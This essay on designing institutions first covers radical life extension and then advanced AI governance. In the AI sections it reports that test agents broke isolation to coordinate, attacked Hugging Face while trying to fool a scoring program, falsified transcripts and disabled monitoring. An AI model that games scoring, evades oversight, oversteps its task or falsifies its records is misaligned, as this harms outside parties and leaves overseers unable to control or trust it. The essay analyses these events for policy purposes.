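Treatments will probably come in small steps. Another of Cotton-Barratt's readers compares each advance to a button that adds one healthy year, and points out that society could watch the effects and adjust before pressing it again. Small steps do not remove the danger, because a 75-year-old ruler who gains ten years may live to receive the next treatment. They also leave no obvious day to begin reforms. But they give governments time. Even if doctors could stop ageing completely tomorrow, a 60-year-old dictator would not outlive his normal lifespan for about two decades, and Britain needed only nine years to set up its authority for embryo research. Governments can support the medicine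 and reform their institutions at the same time, provided they start the reforms when the first treatments succeed.

### A longer stake in the future

People who expect to live for centuries have more to lose from a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A person with 40 years left has about a 4 per cent chance of dying in it. For a person who does not age, and whose other risks of death also total 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 50 per cent, because the catastrophe is as likely to kill them as everything else combined.

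| | Person with 40 years left | Person who does not age |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying in the catastrophe | 4% | 50% |
| Chance if society halves the yearly risk of catastrophe | 2% | 33% |
| Life expectancy gained from halving it | 0.4 years | 167 years |

On these figures, the ageless person has about 400 times as much to gain from safety. Some advocates conclude that ending ageing would reduce existential risk, because voters would start to care about the distant future.

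That hope depends on how patient people are. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the gain of 167 years shrinks to the equivalent of half a year now, less than three times the gain of the person with 40 years left. Safety is also a public good, so an ageless voter could still leave others to pay for it. If the worst risks will arrive within a few decades, most people alive today already have a strong personal reason to prevent them, yet governments spend little on this. Longer lives would probably make people somewhat more careful, but designers of institutions should not rely on that.

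### Unequal access and civic life

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called life extension a negative externality, meaning that it is rational and desirable for each individual but may harm society. He did not call for a ban, which he thought unworkable. In its reply, Reason (2003) deals mainly with another of his fears, a world full of nursing homes, and says that the research aims to keep people younger for longer rather than older for longer. That is a good answer about health, but it does not address the externality, because a healthy 150-year-old can hold on to a post or a fortune more effectively than a frail one. Governments usually deal with an externality such as pollution by regulating or taxing the harm, which for life extension would mean rules about posts and fortunes.

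Unequal access to life extension could also weaken citizens' concern for one another. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, imagines a therapy that raises life expectancy from 80 to 160 years and goes mostly to the rich. Democracy requires citizens to take each other's interests seriously, and he thinks they find this easier when their lives follow a similar course. Turning 50 means something different to a person who expects another 30 years than to one who expects another 110. Wealthy people already tend to blame poverty on supposed defects in the poor, and he fears that they would come to see shorter-lived citizens as another kind of creature. Blake offers no direct evidence for this effect and does not consider it a sufficient reason to reject the technology.

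### Limits on time in office

Samuel Moyn, a legal historian, wants age limits for political office in the United States. He describes a country where the old dominate elections, good jobs, housing and wealth, and where the median federal judge is 68 (*Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’*, Moyn). Age limits make some sense because old age brings decline, so they would make very little sense if people stopped ageing. In a population whose yearly risk of death had been 0.1 per cent for many centuries, an age limit of 75 would bar about 94 per cent of adults from office.

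A limit on time in office works at any lifespan, but it has to cover every powerful post a leader might move to. Vladimir Putin became prime minister when his presidential terms ran out in 2008 and remained the most powerful person in Russia. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 but kept great influence as head of the security council until his successor forced him out in 2022. Leaders can also get around a limit through their families. Former dictators and their children have won the top office in about a fifth of the new democracies since the mid-1970s, according to *Why We Elect Former Dictators and Their Children* (2026).

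Kristin McKie found that about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get around the term limit, and about half of those failed, so roughly one in six succeeded. If that rate applied to a country where a leader reached the limit every eight years, the chance of at least one successful evasion in a century would be about 89 per cent. Stable democracies do much better than the average, but a single evasion is more serious if the leader does not age. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009. Twelve stayed at least another decade or died in office, and the thirteenth, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, fell to a revolt after seven years.

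A term limit holds only if courts, rival parties and soldiers are ready to enforce it against a popular leader, so these institutions must be strong before a leader tests it. The wording of the limit can help by ensuring that a sitting president gains nothing from changing it. Under South Korea's constitution, an amendment to lengthen the president's term or allow re-election does not apply to the president in office when it is proposed. But presidents can also challenge the limit in court. In 2017 Bolivia's constitutional tribunal let Evo Morales run again on the ground that term limits violated his human rights. That claim would sound more reasonable from a politician with 600 years to live, so designers might let former leaders return after a long gap, perhaps 30 years, in which other people could build up power of their own.

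### Judges and professors

The nine judges of the United States Supreme Court hold their posts for life. If each had a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of death, one would die about every 111 years. Presidents would then depend on judges choosing to retire, which they would probably do only under a president they liked, as some do now. Staggered terms of 18 years would open a seat every two years, however long judges lived. Most American scholars think such a change would need a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states would have to ratify. An amendment would be easier to pass now, while nobody knows which side's judges would otherwise stay for centuries. The Senate could still evade it by refusing to vote on a nominee, as it did in 2016, so the amendment would also have to specify who fills a seat when the Senate does nothing.

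Sandberg suggests that nobody should hold the same ordinary job for more than a century, but that limit would hardly affect universities for generations. A limit of 35 or 40 years would come closer to the turnover that death and retirement produce today. Professors need secure posts so that they can publish unpopular findings, and one long fixed term would protect them nearly as well as tenure for life. American law has banned mandatory retirement of professors on grounds of age since 1994, but a limit based on years in the post might be lawful. Professors could evade the limit by moving to a neighboring laboratory and keeping their grants, so funders would have to reserve some money for newcomers. Azoulay's results suggest that funders should do this even where no one is keeping newcomers out.

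### Fortunes whose owners do not die

An inheritance tax raises almost nothing if hardly anyone dies. A fortune that grows 3 per cent a year after inflation becomes 19 times larger in a century and about 370 times larger in two. Sandberg notes that people once inherited the family farm when they were old enough to run it, but heirs now often wait until they are near retirement. With much longer lives, most would wait for centuries.

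Governments already tax some owners that never die. In Britain many trusts pay up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years. Canada taxes most trusts every 21 years as if they had sold everything they own. Legislators could apply either rule to people above some level of wealth. The rate would matter, because even with a 6 per cent tax every ten years, a fortune growing at 3 per cent a year would become about ten times larger in a century.

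Collecting the tax requires registers of who owns what, agreed methods of valuation, and treaties under which countries share the information. These take years to set up, and large fortunes are easy to move. England faced a similar problem in 1279, when Edward I forbade people to give land to monasteries without permission, partly because monasteries never died and so never owed the payments due at a landowner's death. Lawyers got around the statute by having donors give the land to someone else to hold for the monastery's benefit, and Parliament did not close that gap until 1391.

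### Access and price

Ordinary people's access to a treatment for ageing will depend largely on whether it is a cheap pill or a procedure made for each patient. Governments can influence the price if they bargain early. A cure for hepatitis C cost $84,000 a course when it went on sale in the United States in 2013. Egypt, which had millions of infected people and could license local manufacturers, soon negotiated a price of $900.

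Health systems also need a legal basis for paying for medicines that treat ageing. Regulators approve drugs and insurers cover them as treatments for particular diseases, which is one reason Life Biosciences began with glaucoma. If a health service does not recognise ageing as something to treat, the first effective medicine would go only to people who can pay for it themselves. Before that happens, legislators could decide how to judge such medicines and promise public payment for any that pass. Rich patients would still get new treatments a few years early at private clinics abroad, but a gap that short would do little damage. Blake's fears would come true only if it lasted for decades.

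Fair access to longevity treatments would include dictators. Democracies might use sanctions to deny a dictator these treatments, but his intelligence service could easily smuggle in enough for him.

### Pensions

Suppose people start work at 25, retire at 65 and die at 85, so they work two years for each year of retirement. If they lived to 160 and still retired at 65, they would work for 40 years and draw a pension for 95, and in a stable population each worker would support more than two pensioners. To keep the original ratio of work to retirement, they would have to retire at 115. Voters are unlikely to accept such a large increase in one step, so the adjustment has to be automatic and gradual.

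Several European countries, including Denmark and Finland, already link the retirement age to life expectancy, but politicians can break the link when it becomes unpopular. Slovakia's parliament capped the retirement age at 64 in 2019, two years after its link took effect, and restored the link in 2022. Longer lives would make breaking the link more tempting, because pensioners would be a growing share of voters. The link would also be unfair to people who could not get life-extending treatment or whose health failed anyway. A government would need a good disability pension in place first, so that people stop work when they are unable to do it rather than at a set age.

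### Review as lifespans rise

Nobody can say now what the right term of office or tax interval will be when people live to 150. Legislators could set a date for reviewing these rules, with a sunset clause to force a decision, but the date might fall long before or after lifespans increase. A review triggered by a fall in death rates among treated people would be better timed. Average life expectancy would change too slowly to serve as the trigger, since only a few people would have the treatment at first. About 5 per cent of 80-year-olds in rich countries die each year. If the rate among treated 80-year-olds stayed below 2.5 per cent for three years, the law could require an independent commission to propose new limits and parliament to vote on them.

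Among 10,000 treated people of that age, about 250 would die each year instead of about 500, a difference far too large to be chance. The comparison could still be misleading, because the first patients would be richer and healthier than other people their age. A similar mistake may explain metformin's early promise. The commission would therefore need a register of treated people and similar untreated people, and data collection has to start before the results matter. Sandberg would let people try experimental treatments if they share what happens to them.

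Rulers would probably stay off the register. Uzbekistan's government treated Karimov's health as a state secret, and a dictator whose rivals were waiting for him to die would have good reason to hide how long he expected to live, though he could not hide how long he had been in office.

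## Designing institutions for advanced AI

Advanced AI may leave legislators much less time to prepare than radical life extension would. OpenAI noticed irregular behaviour by its AI agents in May 2026, and in July about 700 of them attacked another company. The EU, California and New York had already written laws for the most capable models, but none of those laws clearly required OpenAI to report the attack.

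### What existing institutions can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act came into force in stages from August 2024. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that for the first two years the EU's AI Office could only engage informally with companies that make general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Office can also restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine a company for refusing to answer questions.

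The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries "systemic risk". Its maker must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds details, such as a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

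California relies mainly on disclosure. Its law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit such risks. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

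California can therefore punish a company for breaking its promises, but the company decides what to promise. It may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes, whereas the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion.

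New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses many of California's definitions but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that an Illinois law also starts in 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection from the New York law during negotiations.

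Other public bodies depend on companies' cooperation. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 without legal power to demand access to models, so it tests those that companies agree to share. Its American counterpart works the same way. Such institutes can still publish unwelcome findings. In December 2026, the British institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

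In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel writes a yearly summary of existing research. It has no inspectors, and its mandate bars it from prescribing policy and excludes military AI, the subject on which rival states most need a trusted source of facts.

| Institution | What it can compel | What it can only request | Status in December 2026 |
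|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, access to models, measures to reduce risk | Signatures on the code of practice | Full powers since August |
| California | A published framework, compliance with it, incident reports | Stricter safeguards than the company has chosen | In force since January |
| New York | Registration, a published framework, faster incident reports | Outside audits | In force from January 2027 |
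| National AI institutes | Nothing | Models to test | Working by agreement with companies |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nothing | Evidence from researchers, agreement from governments | Created in August 2025 |
| Company safety frameworks | Whatever managers order their own staff to do | Similar restraint from competitors | Required by law in California |

None of the public bodies has a trigger for halting development. The laws cover developers based on computing power. In California and New York, what developers must report depends mainly on whether harm has occurred. Company frameworks contain capability thresholds, but each company judges whether it has crossed one and can change its planned response. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the least careful company could lower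 the standard for others.

The public bodies also started with few staff. The EU unit that enforces the rules on frontier models had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the law's oversight office made its first full-time hire nine months later (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, about six weeks before the law was to take effect (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

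### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a test of hacking skill in which tens of thousands of agents tried to exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and one agent gave others hundreds of assignments.

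Many of the agents were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored the test. On 11 July this led to an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

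OpenAI itself made the attack public on 21 July. It then invited three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were not paid, although they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI gave them some 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To read them all in six days, each investigator would have had to read more than 70 very long transcripts a day, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

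OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity in May and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had responded or what it planned to change. The San Francisco news site Mission Local quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who praised the report but said it barely covered OpenAI's failures as an organisation. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about what the agents did and why, but almost none about what managers knew beforehand.

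### Which duties applied

California's law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

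Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, so only the clause on deception could have applied. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. But the agents were mainly trying to deceive a scoring program, and the clause excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the exclusion. In August, an official from the state's emergency services office told legislators that the office had decided the attack "did not meet the threshold".

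Governor Gavin Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The law requires a state department to recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. That requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to reconsider it on their own initiative.

European law came closer. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, and the duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce that duty until three weeks after the attack. A trade group quoted by Tech Policy Press called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and at least one of the models involved was internal. The exemption made sense when the main danger came from products in customers' hands,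 but a model can now attack outsiders during a test.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have done better. It would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, and its author, Scott Wiener, believes its reporting rules would have covered the attack. Wiener is not a neutral judge, and nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time. The bill's $100 million cost threshold is outdated, but it would still have covered OpenAI, whose models cost far more than that to train.

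### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California had more leverage than most because OpenAI signed a binding agreement when the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed it to restructure in 2025. The agreement requires the company to keep an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But a committee that focuses on releases could easily miss the danger of an internal test.

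Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public and of being a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI said in response that every major AI company has found the same problem, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

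The suit shows that officials can act without a new AI law, but probably not quickly. Several Californian cities and counties sued lead paint makers for creating a public nuisance, in a case that began in 2000 and was settled in 2019.

Litigation may make companies less candid. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents had disabled monitoring. A company that sees its published reports quoted in a lawsuit has a reason to publish less next time. American aviation law addresses this problem by separating safety investigations from lawsuits. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but nobody may use the Board's report in a suit for damages. Victims can still sue and prove the facts in other ways. AI has no equivalent, although The Decoder reports that METR has urged companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and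 have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outsiders work inside the companies for longer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

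| | August investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Records from dates that OpenAI chose | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories | Confidential information |
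| Publication | After OpenAI's review | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI may request a delay |

Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work permanently inside large banks. The access may well be comparable, and METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report showed how much an evaluator's opinion can change after it sees evidence that a company withholds from the public. But bank examiners have a legal right of entry that a bank cannot revoke, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can presumably withdraw the invitation. Evaluators can publish alarming findings but cannot order anyone to stop.

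Depending on a company's invitation can influence outsiders' judgement even when everyone is honest. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. Legal powers would reduce this pressure but not remove it. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, said the Reserve Bank fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The Reserve Bank denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

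### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need insiders who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

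The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence is in private messages and confidential policies. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control information that could help a thief or a competitor, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while trying to inform an evaluator. But whatever OpenAI intended, colleagues who saw the dismissals will probably be more careful about what they tell METR.

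California's whistleblower protection might not help in such a case. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it does not mention private evaluators. Legislators could add them, or companies could agree in writing on what staff may tell an evaluator and have an independent party settle disputes. Either change would take little effort and would also protect companies, because staff would know in advance which secrets they had to keep.

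### A ban, licences, liability or restraint

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Officials now lack the authority to stop a project before it hurts anyone. The bill would give them that authority, and they could use it even without a reliable test for alignment.

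The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any ban based on a broad list of precursor traits has this problem, but narrowing the list lets developers avoid the ban by changing a detail. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is easier to explain to voters, but AI already does much of the programming at leading companies, so legislators would have to decide how much AI help to allow. An American ban would also not stop foreign developers unless a treaty followed.

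Licensing would let development continue but require permission at some point. A Senate draft bill comes close to this. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Licensing fills the same gap in authority as a ban, with less disruption. Its main weakness is that it depends on a reliable safety test, which officials still lack. Authority over releases alone would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

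Others prefer to make companies disclose more and hold them liable for harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would go further by requiring audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

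Liability gives companies a reason to act on what they disclose, but it works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would benefit society, but the company would expect to save money by not adopting it. Compulsory insurance would not close the whole gap, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. For a risk of extinction, liability adds no incentive to the owners' existing wish to survive.

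Supporters of restraint would add no new rules for now. In 2024 eight members of Congress opposed SB 1047, partly because they considered its dangers hypothetical. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret opposing it, though Khanna does not favour restraint in general and wants federal regulation instead. The best evidence for restraint is that OpenAI disclosed the attack without a legal duty and that California could sue under existing law. Restraint also avoids writing today's guesses into law. But it leaves gaps in the current rules, and the public would still depend on companies choosing to disclose attacks, which another company may not do.

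Each proposal needs better information than officials have now. Inspectors would have to detect a banned project, a licensing body would have to judge evidence, and courts would have to establish facts. Even people who prefer to wait need a way to tell when to act. A right to investigate serious incidents, including internal company incidents that hurt nobody, is therefore a sensible first step for all sides. It also fits radical optionality, a strategy that favours building such capacity before writing restrictive rules. It does not settle whether officials should have the power to stop a project, and investigators who could only write reports might see a disaster developing and be unable to stop it. A power to order a short emergency halt, which would lapse unless a wider body renewed it, would address that problem with less risk than a new department with permanent powers.

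### Institutions for the agents themselves

All these proposals govern companies. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, the sociologist Petter Törnberg (2026) argues that large populations of AI agents need institutions of their own. He starts from the attack on Hugging Face, where agents invented roles and conventions that nobody had planned and together did things that isolated agents probably could not. He argues that training each model separately will not be enough, because well-behaved agents can still produce bad results as a group.

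Törnberg separates what a group of agents can achieve from whether it keeps to purposes that people have set. A rule can improve the first and damage the second. Agents that share everything they learn will work faster, but they can also organise a conspiracy more easily. He takes seven principles from research on human institutions, including Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources:

1. Agents that benefit from a common resource must contribute to it.
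2. Those with authority over others must give reasons, and others can appeal.
3. Different bodies produce work and judge it.
4. Judgements come from independent sources.
5. The system rewards agents for finding and correcting errors.
6. People set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods.
7. People monitor the results and revise the rules.

His main example is scientific publishing. Agents can write papers far faster than anyone can check them, so a journal could require an agent's operator to earn credits by reviewing papers before submitting any. Agents might then write shallow reviews or praise each other's work, so the journal would have to check the reviews too. Independent reviews are also harder to get from agents than from people. Ten reviewers running copies of one model may all miss the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. A journal could choose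 reviewers that run on different companies' models and record each opinion before the reviewers see the others.

Reputation and punishment work poorly on agents that their operators can copy, delete or rename. Törnberg therefore proposes holding an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent and keeping records of what it does. This would let ordinary law apply, because a court can fine an operator but not an agent. The records would have to be stored where agents cannot alter them, since agents in the July attack tried to falsify theirs.

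Törnberg admits that nobody knows whether principles drawn from human societies will work on AI, but researchers can test them in ways they can't with countries. They could give two groups of agents the same models, tasks and computing power, require review in only one, and compare how many planted errors each group catches and how often its agents coordinate without permission. Törnberg has built a journal for AI researchers, MoltJournal, to show how such rules could work, and he declares this as a competing interest. He reports no experimental results yet, so his principles are hypotheses. Experiments also cannot show whether the goals people set are legitimate, and a dictator could use well-designed institutions to keep an army of agents loyal.

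### Closing the gaps

Some of the gaps can be closed without new laws. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential incident reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. At the other extreme, verifying an international pause would need a treaty, trained inspectors and equipment that does not yet exist.

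The lead times in the table are rough estimates based on how long similar steps have taken. Work on several gaps could happen at the same time, and a government might move faster if it were frightened enough. But the attack on Hugging Face came only two months after the first irregular activity that OpenAI noticed, so even the quicker remedies would have been too slow if officials had waited for that warning.

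| Gap | Possible remedy | Likely lead time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States cannot see one another's incident reports | Share them through an existing platform | Several months | No new legislation needed |
| Staff may fear talking to evaluators | Written rules and wider whistleblower protection | Months for companies, about a year for a state | SB 53 took a year from bill to force |
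| Serious incidents without injuries may go unreported | Change the definition of a critical safety incident | About a year | The same |
| Regulators have few specialists | Recruit and train them | One to two years | New York took nine months to make its first full-time hire |
| Investigators depend on a company's permission | A legal right of access after serious incidents | One to two years for a state, longer for Congress | New York's law took nearly two years from bill to force |
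| No American regulator can halt a dangerous internal project | A federal law with a limited emergency power | Two to five years | The EU took over five years from proposing its Act to full powers over AI models |
| Nobody has tested rules for large groups of agents | Controlled experiments | One to three years for first results | Researchers already have the agents and can vary the rules |
| No international body can verify a pause | A treaty, inspectors and monitoring of chips | Six to ten years | The treaties on biological weapons and outer space |
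| Nobody has a reliable test of a model's goals | Technical research | Unknown | No comparable success |
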